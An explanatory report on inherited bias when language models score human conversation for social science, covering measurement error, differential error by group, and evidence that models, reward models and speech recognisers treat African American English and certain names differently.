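# Inherited bias in language models that score human conversation for social science

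## What does it mean to measure conversation with a language model?

Social scientists have long measured conversation by scoring transcripts. To study whether citizens' panels make people more respectful, or whether teachers speak more warmly to some pupils than to others, a researcher needs a respect or warmth score for each passage. Until recently, that mostly meant training people to read the passages one at a time. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have instead used language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The model takes in a passage and returns a label or a number, which the researcher treats as data.

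Scoring conversation with a language model is fast and very cheap. But a model learns from text people wrote and judgements people made, so their prejudices can end up in its scores. Inherited bias is a systematic tendency in a model's scores that comes from its training data or from the people who labelled that data. If the tendency depends on who is speaking, two groups who talk in the same way can get different scores, and a study can report a difference between them that exists only in the model's scores.

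### From a recording to a data point

Researchers at Stanford run an online platform where small groups, typically 5 to 12 people, discuss policy proposals by video. Software manages the speaking queue instead of a human moderator, and each speaker gets up to 45 seconds. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to score what people said there.

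Speech-to-text software first transcribes the recording, and it makes mistakes. Gelauff and colleagues discarded contributions shorter than 100 characters, partly because short transcripts are less reliable. Transcription can also introduce bias before a language model is involved. If the software handles some accents badly, the model receives garbled versions of those speakers' arguments.

The researchers wanted to measure the "quality" of a contribution, which is a construct, an abstract property that can't be read directly from a transcript. They split it into four criteria: whether a statement offers justification, whether it is novel, whether it builds on the conversation, and whether it is likely to improve the discussion that follows. They turned each criterion into a sentence to agree or disagree with. The sentence for justification was "This statement includes examples or anecdotes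 to support the speaker's point." This is much narrower than justification, because someone who argues tightly from a principle but gives no examples or anecdotes should score badly if the sentence is read literally.

In the prompt, meaning the text sent to the model, the team told GPT-4 that it was helping a research study, named the topic, warned that the transcript was noisy, and explained a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The prompt also included everything said earlier on the same agenda item, followed by the statement to rate. GPT-4 had to reply with a rating and a one-sentence reason. The team developed the wording by testing it on ten randomly chosen contributions. Scoring a 45-minute discussion cost under $4.

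Gelauff and colleagues used the scores to check whether prompting quiet people to speak lowers the quality of what they say. The platform sends a pop-up nudge to people who have been silent for three minutes, and randomly withholds some nudges for research. People who got a nudge were about 65% more likely to ask to speak in the next 30 seconds. Average scores were 0.03 to 0.07 points higher after a real nudge than after a withheld one. Relying on GPT-4's ratings, Gelauff and colleagues concluded that nudges bring in more ideas without lowering quality.

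A newer experiment carries the number all the way into a regression. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 three-person text chats about policy. Some had first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own views. Google's open model Gemma-4-31b-it then coded every message on the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that political scientists devised for parliamentary debates. The version used here has seven dimensions, among them respect for groups and level of justification. The model coded each message three times. The researchers averaged the runs, added up the dimensions, and averaged over the relevant messages in a group, which left one number per group. In simplified form, the regression was:

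group's average score = β × (chatbot reflection or not) + controls + error

β was 0.23 points, a small-to-moderate effect, relative to groups that had watched an unrelated video. The regression treats the score as it would age or income, so any mistake made between the typed message and the group average ends up in β or in the error term, and it matters a great deal which one.

### Labels, scores and comparisons

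Researchers ask models for measurements in three main ways. Annotation means assigning a passage to a category, such as hostile or not hostile; Gemma did this when it sorted messages into relevant and off-topic. Direct scoring asks for a number on a scale, like GPT-4's 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison the model sees two passages and picks the one with more of the quality, say the more negative of two campaign advertisements. A statistical model then converts many such choices into a score for each text. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text *i* a hidden strength *z* and assumes

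P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

Two texts of equal strength each win half the time, and a text one unit stronger than the other wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths that best explain the observed choices.

Direct scoring is the simplest of these, but the scores can cluster on a few numbers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found this in five open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, which scored American political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, while the scores derived from human comparisons were spread along the scale.

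Researchers can partly remedy this by using the probabilities a model assigns to each possible number before it answers, and averaging over them instead of taking the most likely digit. If a model puts 60% on 6 and 40% on 8, the score becomes 6.8. With this averaging and five worked examples in the prompt, direct scoring matched or beat pairwise comparison on all three of Licht and colleagues' datasets, whereas human coders tend to do better with pairs. But averaging helps little when a model is nearly certain of its first choice, and many commercial services reveal few of the probabilities. Training a much smaller model for the specific task was also a good option with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

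Bunching is easy to miss because a model can put texts in the right order and still get the distances between their scores wrong. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen 2.5 72B but made larger errors in the scores. That may be tolerable for a researcher who only needs a ranking, but a comparison of two groups' average scores depends on the distances.

### How common the practice is

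Much of the early enthusiasm for labeling text with language models traces back to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). In spring 2023, Gilardi and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to label 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. It was more accurate than paid online workers by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. They measured accuracy as agreement with trained annotators, and only on texts where both annotators had agreed, which leaves out the contested cases. The model's labels also matched across repeated runs far more often (91% to 97% of the time) than trained annotators' labels matched each other (79%). This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

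The model is long obsolete, but a newer paper makes a similar claim. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, compared OpenAI's GPT models with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found the models "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". Two of the three researchers did the work at OpenAI. Their software package, GABRIEL, has ready-made functions for classification, rating from 0 to 100 and pairwise ranking, and OpenAI's *Scaling social science research* presents it as needing minimal technical background. The researchers estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes costs about $1,100 with GPT-5 and about $700,000 with human readers. At those prices, scoring text with language models seems unlikely to stay rare.

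Using a language model to measure social concepts was still rare in the most prestigious journals until late 2025. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers published since 2022 in eight leading journals and found that 27 of them, a little over 1%, prompted a language model to measure a social concept. None of the 27 dates from 2022. They contained 50 separate measurement tasks, of which 47 involved annotating or coding data and three involved simulating survey respondents. Top journals publish slowly, so the count probably understates how much social scientists were using language models this way by late 2025.

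Desai and colleagues recorded some worrying habits, given that the measurements were usually inputs to the main analysis. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". The score then depends on whatever associations the model picked up in training. Some researchers also discarded texts that triggered a content filter. If one group's speech triggers the filter more often, more of that group's data are lost before scoring. Checks against outside evidence were patchy, and the papers reported none for eight tasks.

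### Random, uniform and differential error

Every measurement has errors, human ones included. How much damage they do depends on their pattern.

Random error pushes scores up and down unpredictably. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) simulate student data in which the specificity of a student's goals predicts performance with a true slope of 0.50. Adding random error to the specificity scores shrank the estimated slope to 0.29, which made the relationship look weaker but did not reverse it. When the random error is in the outcome instead, the slope estimate from an ordinary linear regression is still correct on average, but less precise.

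Uniform systematic error shifts every score by the same amount. This makes averages wrong but doesn't affect comparisons. When Fang and colleagues raised every specificity score by one point, the slope stayed at 0.49, the same as with error-free scores. GPT-4 may have made a similar error in the deliberation study. Eight research assistants rated 30 of the statements and gave an average of 3.14 for justification, while GPT-4 gave 2.50. If GPT-4 scores everyone 0.64 lower, comparisons between rooms or between speakers are unaffected.

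Differential error is measurement error that varies with a characteristic of the speaker or text, such as group membership. It can make a false difference appear, or hide or reverse a real one. Statisticians often define it more narrowly. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) defines error in an explanatory variable as differential if it still depends on the outcome after accounting for the other explanatory variables.

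Gelauff and colleagues split their 30 statements by the speaker's gender to check whether GPT-4's bias differed between men and women. On novelty, GPT-4 scored men's statements 0.62 points lower than the human raters did, and women's 0.21 points lower. If this difference is real, a comparison of men and women based on GPT-4's scores would favour women by 0.41 points more than one based on the human scores. The estimate is uncertain, because there were only 15 statements from each gender and the raters agreed only weakly about novelty. Gelauff and colleagues considered the bias more or less consistent across genders and asked for more data. Still, 0.41 points is several times the size of the nudge differences in the same study. Random assignment gives the nudge result some protection, since men and women were equally likely to have a nudge withheld, but a direct comparison of men's and women's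 contributions would have no such protection.

Random assignment does not remove measurement error that varies with the treatment. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemma-4-31b-it served as both the reflective chatbot and the judge. If participants picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing and the judge scores that phrasing higher, part of β is measurement error. Nothing in their results shows that this happened, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced similar group scores, though the two models could share the same bias.

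Their human check also shows that a high rate of raw agreement can mean little. On respect for groups, Gemma's code exactly matched the human raters' for 73% of the messages, yet there was almost no correlation between the two (0.05). Most messages say nothing explicit about the groups a policy affects, so Gemma and the raters give them the same middle code. Among the messages whose scores varied, Gemma and the raters did not agree on which showed more respect.

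### A false gap between two equal groups

With categories, a little arithmetic shows how differential error produces a finding. Suppose a model labels messages as hostile or not. Its false negative rate is the share of hostile messages that it labels as not hostile, and its false positive rate is the share of non-hostile messages that it labels as hostile. The proportion of messages that the model reports as hostile is then

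measured prevalence = (1 − false negative rate) × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

The first term counts the hostile messages that the model correctly flags, and the second counts the harmless ones it flags by mistake. This relationship is an old result in the statistics of imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

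Suppose that 20% of the messages from each of two groups, A and B, are hostile. The model misses 20% of the hostile messages in both groups. It wrongly flags 5% of group A's non-hostile messages and 15% of group B's, perhaps because it classifies B's dialect as aggressive. With 1,000 messages from each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile messages | 200 | 200 |
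| Hostile messages caught | 160 | 160 |
| Non-hostile messages wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Total reported as hostile | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |
| Messages labelled correctly | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) |

The model's labels make group B appear 8 percentage points more hostile than group A, although the two groups are equally hostile. Group A's figure is exactly right only because 40 missed hostile messages and 40 false alarms cancel out.

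The usual safeguards would not catch this. Pooled accuracy is 88%, which many papers would report as a good result. A significance test does not help either, because the gap is about four times its standard error if the messages are independent, and collecting more messages only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the model had group A's error rates in both groups, its estimate would have been 20% for each. A real gap of 8 points would then have appeared as 6, so errors that are equal across groups shrink a real difference but do not create a false one.

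TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier that predates today's chat models, on 448,000 news-site comments in November 2022. It was 92% accurate against human labels, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity.

False positives distort the measurement more when the behaviour is rare, because the model could wrongly flag almost every message. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the content being measured makes up 0.1% of a collection. A false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured prevalence, even though the model catches 90% of the real cases. When the two groups have the same true prevalence and the same false negative rate, the false gap between them is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied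 by (1 − true prevalence). At 20% hostility, that is 10 points × 0.8, or 8 points. If only 1% of messages in each group were hostile, as might be true of a polite online deliberation, the false gap would grow to 9.9 points, and the model would label about 6% of messages in group A and 16% in group B as hostile.

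## How do biases in training data reach a score?

If a model wrongly flags 15% of one group's harmless messages and 5% of another's, the difference may come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It may also come from examples that people labelled, or from post-training, when developers train the model further on instructions and human preferences. For spoken conversation, the transcript is another possible source.

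Much of the evidence concerns African American English (some researchers call it African American Language), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. For instance, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Researchers usually compare African American English with mainstream English, the kind found on Wikipedia.

### Associations from pretraining

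During pretraining, a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Over billions of sentences, words that often occur together come to raise each other's probability. If a group's name appears mostly in crime reports, it will make words about crime more likely. A way of speaking can acquire similar associations.

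In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of co-occurrence by altering the training text of OLMo 2, a 2024 family of models whose developers publish the data and intermediate versions. They picked facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They removed the documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" from the latest batch of text and repeated that stretch of training. The model then answered fewer questions about these facts correctly. Its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer, so recent co-occurrence was only part of the explanation. Removing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning.

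Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, looked for associations with dialect in Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, before any post-training. They placed a tweet in African American English in a frame such as "He says '…'. He is" and recorded how probable the model found each of a list of personality traits as the next word. They repeated this with a mainstream English version of the same tweet. For each trait *t*, the association score is

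q(*t*) = average over tweet pairs of log [ P(*t* | African American English version) / P(*t* | mainstream version) ]

A positive score means that the dialect makes the trait more likely, and a score of 0.69 means that it doubles the trait's probability. The researchers also averaged over several frames, because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities a lot.

Llama 3 8B linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English, and neutral traits to mainstream English. A model with such associations could score two groups differently, even though the associations aren't plainly hostile. Almost every model the team tested also linked less prestigious jobs to African American English when the two sets of tweets differed in content, but this is weaker evidence because the tweets' topics could explain it. When the prompt named a racial group instead of quoting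 a tweet, the traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model, though the estimates were noisy because there are few group names to test.

Trait probabilities are only indirect evidence of bias in respect scores. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) audits 19 models to test whether names and dialect change the labels they assign.

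### Scarce and distorted text

A model can only learn how a community talks from the text it is trained on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 large, mostly English pretraining collections for African American English, using a classifier that estimates a text's dialect from its words. They found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in general-purpose collections, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Yet the dialect has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

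These shares are rough and may well be too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out of C4, a widely used web collection. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. The classifier presumably misses some real examples too, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall conclusion.

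The dialect text that does get into training data is often unlike ordinary speech. About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect, the native speakers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media or from forum users exaggerating it. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but their agreement on this was no better than chance, so that figure deserves little weight.

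Developers make the shortage worse when they use automatic filters to remove web pages that look toxic, badly written or not English. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream English. C4's list of banned words made every grammatical feature of the dialect rarer, some much more than others. Most of the filters were less likely to discard transcripts of real conversation than tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

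Deas and colleagues studied collections of text, not the models trained on them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides some evidence on six open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six generally favoured mainstream continuations, even after text in African American English. For example, after the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

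The models also labelled the sentiment of tweets in both dialects as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions of a tweet got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Translation errors could explain some of this disagreement, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the mainstream versions. To check, the researchers translated the tweets back and kept only those whose back-translation got the same label as the original and sounded natural to native speakers. For Gemma 3 27B, this reduced the disagreement only from 15% to 13%. Scarce training text is a plausible reason for the disagreement, but these results don't distinguish it from other causes.

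### The judgements of human labellers

In 2019, two research teams showed how labellers' judgements can carry over into automatic labels. Both teams worked with small classifiers trained for a single task, before researchers began prompting chat models to code data.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which online workers had labelled with categories such as hateful, offensive or abusive. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

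The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Taking the workers' labels as correct, the classifier trained on the smaller collection had a false positive rate for "offensive" of 46% on African American English tweets and 9% on tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94% against 88%. This was possible because the workers had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive. Since the classifier mislabelled under 6% of them overall but 46% of the non-offensive ones, at most about 12% can have been non-offensive. Anyone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

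On a separate set of 56 million tweets, the two classifiers were about twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive or abusive as tweets in white-aligned English. On tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey, the classifier trained on the smaller collection was about 1.5 times as likely to label African Americans' tweets offensive as white people's. These tweets had no human labels, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

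In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern more widely. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran it on tweets by people whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. In 9 of 11 comparisons, Black-aligned tweets were significantly more likely to get the negative label. One classifier labelled 17% of Black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. Even a classifier trained on expert labels, from feminist and anti-racist activists, flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets, although it rarely flagged either group.

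Some of this gap may be real, because the two sets of tweets could contain different amounts of abuse. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Without true labels for abuse or for the writers' race, they could not determine how much of the remaining gaps was error.

The way the data was collected probably also contributed. Researchers built several of the datasets by searching for words on hate-speech lists. Some of those words are common in everyday African American English, so one dataset contained far too much of the dialect, much of it labelled offensive. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensive language, even if every label was defensible.

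An experiment by Sap and colleagues provides the most direct evidence about labellers. They asked three separate groups of online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text answered yes for 42.5% of the African American English tweets. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were also told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the writer's likely race. The team also asked whether the tweets offended the workers themselves, and on that question only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

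So the same words got different labels depending on what the workers knew about the writer. The experiment does not show which labels were right. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), describes a later study led by Sap, from 2022, in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

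Social scientists who prompt a general-purpose model may still have this problem, because people's labels enter whenever a researcher puts worked examples in the prompt or trains a small model on hand-coded passages. Both methods did well in the tests by Licht and colleagues. If the hand coders misread a dialect, the model may well learn to misread it too.

### Rewards for certain styles

Post-training also depends on human judgements. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which rates any answer with a number. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model favours a style, the main model may come to favour it too.

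In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models built on language models from 2023 and 2024. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and converted all the text into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. After the conversion, every reward model picked the preferred answer less often, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

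All 17 models also gave the converted answers lower rewards than the mainstream originals, by roughly half to one standard deviation. They rewarded mainstream answers more even when the prompt was in African American English. The preference was much less consistent for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, where some reward models favoured mainstream English and a slightly larger number favoured African American English.

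This contrast makes the main result hard to interpret. The reward models may have been penalising awkward text, since students who speak the dialect had rated one set of conversion rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On the other hand, the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models are not built to judge. The fall in accuracy was measured only on converted text, so awkward wording may explain that too.

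There is also some evidence on the effect of training a model with such a reward model. Barnhart and colleagues post-trained Llama 3 8B with one of the 17, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose accuracy fell by 5 points on the converted text. The trained model's links between dialect and personality traits kept the same overall pattern. Two other methods of preference training did little to change it, and neither did preference data that the team had machine-translated into African American English. The dialect associations of Mistral 7B also barely changed. These training runs were short and far lighter than what a company does before release. They suggest that modest preference training leaves the associations from pretraining in place, but there is less evidence that it adds a new dialect bias to scores.

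Reward models can also be biased towards features of style other than dialect. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models favoured longer answers and penalised expressions of uncertainty. If a model did the same when scoring a deliberation, it would give lower scores to people who speak briefly or hedge. This is a conjecture, but researchers could easily test the effect of hedging by adding "I think" or "maybe" to a statement and comparing the scores.

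### Errors in the transcript

The usual measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) / words actually spoken

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open speech recognisers. One test used about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain a gap in errors between groups. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers, and the gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for all but OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3.

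| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine recognisers on these recordings, and it made fewer errors than Whisper for both Black and white speakers. But its error rate was three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. A researcher comparing the two groups might therefore be better off with Whisper, even though it is less accurate.

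Whisper-large-v3 did badly in a different way on Indian-accented English. It got 19% of words wrong, more than the much smaller Whisper-small, and about half of its errors were words that the speaker had never said. Many were loops of repeated phrases, which are easy to spot, but a few were fluent inventions that a model scoring the transcript cannot detect. For example, one speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

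Pauses and background noise, both normal in a group video call, can widen the gaps in error rates between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. Background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but did not raise it for Canadian ones.

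Ginjala and colleagues cite an earlier example of these gaps, a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The 2026 recordings are of people reading aloud, so they leave out dialect grammar, interruptions and much else that makes conversation hard to transcribe. The gaps in a real discussion could be larger or smaller.

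How much a transcription error matters depends on the construct being scored. In the Stanford deliberations, GPT-4 rated whether a speaker gave examples or anecdotes. If the speech recogniser garbles an example, the speaker loses credit for it. The same mistake might not affect a score for warmth.

Machine translation can cause similar trouble when participants speak different languages or dialects. A translation can make a speaker sound colder or more formal, which is much harder to notice than an outright failure. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Gemini 3 Flash failed on only 16 of the 17,495 tweets, ten of them because a safety filter blocked the text.

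### Testing whether the data cause the bias

Most of this evidence matches a pattern in the training data with a pattern in the model's output. African American English is scarce in pretraining text, and models treat it differently, but that does not prove that the scarcity causes the difference. A causal test would change the suspected text, retrain the model with everything else the same, and compare how the two versions score the same passages.

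Nadkarni and colleagues ran a test of this kind for gender. They gave OLMo 2 sentences with two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They picked out sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for a profession and wrong when it didn't. Then they went back to an earlier version of the model, found documents mentioning those professions in the text it would be trained on next, and swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones. After retraining on the altered text, the model had a smaller gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The gap shrank in both models they tried, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and for professions stereotyped as male and as female.

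Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times because even identical training runs gave slightly different models. Their result also agrees with an earlier pronoun-swapping experiment by Biderman and colleagues in 2023. This is good evidence that pretraining text can cause a bias. However, Nadkarni and colleagues changed only a short, early stretch of training in fairly small models, and working out whom a pronoun refers to is a very different task from rating a conversation.

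Neither pronoun experiment involved dialect or scoring text. A comparable test for conversation scores might replace the imitations and lyrics that Deas and colleagues found with transcripts of ordinary African American English. The researchers would also have to repeat the post-training and have both versions of the model score the same discussions. This is feasible with an open model like OLMo 2, but outsiders can't do it with GPT-4o or Llama 3 because their developers have not released the pretraining data.

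## How do a speaker's name and dialect change the score?

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o on different data, but they can change the text they ask it to score. In a matched-text test, a researcher makes two versions of a text that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name, a dialect or a party label, and has the model score both. The result is a gap:

gap = average over texts of (score with cue A − score with cue B)

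If the model answers yes or no, the gap between the two versions is the difference in their percentages of yes answers. Both versions have the same content, so the test avoids the main problem with comparing real speakers from two groups, which is that they may talk about different things. It also needs no human reference labels, because changing the speaker's name shouldn't change whether a message is hostile, whatever the right label is. But the test only works if the cue is irrelevant to the construct, which is clearer for names than for dialect.

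Since 1960, sociolinguists have had listeners judge the personality of speakers recorded in two languages or dialects. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to 12 language models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They compared the probabilities each model gave to various adjectives after paired tweets in African American English and mainstream English. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, got similar results, and pooled the two sets. Barnhart and colleagues later used the paired method on Llama 3 8B.

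The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Asking a model about a group is therefore a poor way to predict how it will score that group's speech.

### Names and dialect in 19 models

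Petter Törnberg tested annotation itself in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collecting over 4 million yes-or-no labels from 19 models by nine organisations between January and March 2026. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Newer models could behave differently.

The first experiment used 211 short introductions, such as a name followed by "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg inserted Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white names, 40 of each, and asked 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were more likely than not to be warm, lazy or intelligent. Each minority name was compared with a white name of the same gender.

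Most of the average gaps were a few percentage points or less. The models labelled people with Black names self-disciplined 6.0 points less often than people with white names, warm 2.3 points less often, and aggressive 1.2 points more often. They labelled people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often and sociable 4.0 points less often. Some gaps contradicted stereotypes. For example, 18 of the 19 models labelled people with Arab names angry less often than people with white names.

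About 4% of the name gaps (116 of 2,964, from 19 models × 39 questions × 4 groups) were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg also points to how often the models agree. Eighteen of them labelled people with Black names aggressive more often, although only one of those gaps was significant by itself. This agreement is suggestive, but the 19 results aren't independent, because all the models judged the same names and introductions and probably learned from much of the same text. If a few of the names have odd associations, every model could shift in the same direction.

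The choice of names also affects the size of the gaps. Törnberg used software to pick the names most distinctive of each group, so more typical names might have weaker effects. But the Arab list includes Rajesh and Arlene, which would dilute any effect of Arab names.

For the second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in mainstream English. He then converted them into African American English using nine features of the dialect, such as habitual "be", "ain't" and "-in'" for "-ing". The models answered 14 of the earlier questions about the introductions and labelled the messages for anger and toxicity. Of the 304 gaps, 121 (about 40%) were significant. The two experiments corrected for multiple tests in different ways, so it is better to compare the sizes of the gaps than the number that were significant. The table gives average gaps across the 19 models,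 in percentage points.

| Label | Black names compared with white names | African American English compared with mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |
| Angry message | not tested | +15.3 |
| Toxic message | not tested | +9.1 |

Dialect changed the scores much more than names did, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. The gap in professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points. Llama 4 Maverick, an extreme case, labelled 94% of the mainstream introductions professional and none of the African American English ones. It also labelled the speaker a drug user 27% of the time in African American English, compared with 0.4% in mainstream English.

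Törnberg gave the models lists of ten texts that mixed the two dialects, which may have widened the gaps by making the contrast more noticeable. A researcher who scores one passage at a time might see smaller differences.

### Judging the style or the speaker

The 77-point gap in professional tone isn't all measurement error. "Professional tone" often means the style of language people expect in a formal workplace, which by convention excludes "ain't". Human coders might well have given the same answers. Törnberg replies that African American English follows its own rules, so there is no linguistic basis for the penalty. That is right about the grammar, but what counts as professional is a social convention. A researcher could defend these labels in a study of whether speakers follow workplace conventions, even though those conventions put some speakers at a disadvantage, but not in a study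 of whether speakers are courteous and serious.

The pattern of gaps suggests that register explains much of the dialect gap. The dialect gap is about 86 times the name gap for professional tone, but only 2.5 times for self-discipline, a trait of the person rather than the language. The models also labelled speakers of African American English "educated" 68.8 points less often, but said they had attended university only 6.1 points less often. If the models were mostly inferring schooling, the second gap should have been much larger. However, the introductions contained nothing about education, so the models may rarely have answered yes to the university question in either dialect, which would leave little room for a gap.

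Register can't explain all of these gaps. Dialect is no evidence about intelligence, yet 16 of the 19 models labelled speakers of African American English intelligent less often, with an average gap of 17.9 points across all the models. The gaps in anger and toxicity matter most for research on conversation. If two groups sent the same confrontational messages in different dialects, a study using these models would on average find one group toxic 9 points more often than the other.

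These figures come from only 35 pairs of texts, all by one researcher. Querying the models 144,000 times makes the results for those texts more precise but not more representative of other texts. Törnberg doesn't report having native speakers check the conversions, and some features, such as "real" for "very" or double negatives, may have made a message sound more forceful. The texts may also contain more dialect features than ordinary speech does. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of these features strengthened the models' stereotypes, so gaps in real transcripts could be smaller.

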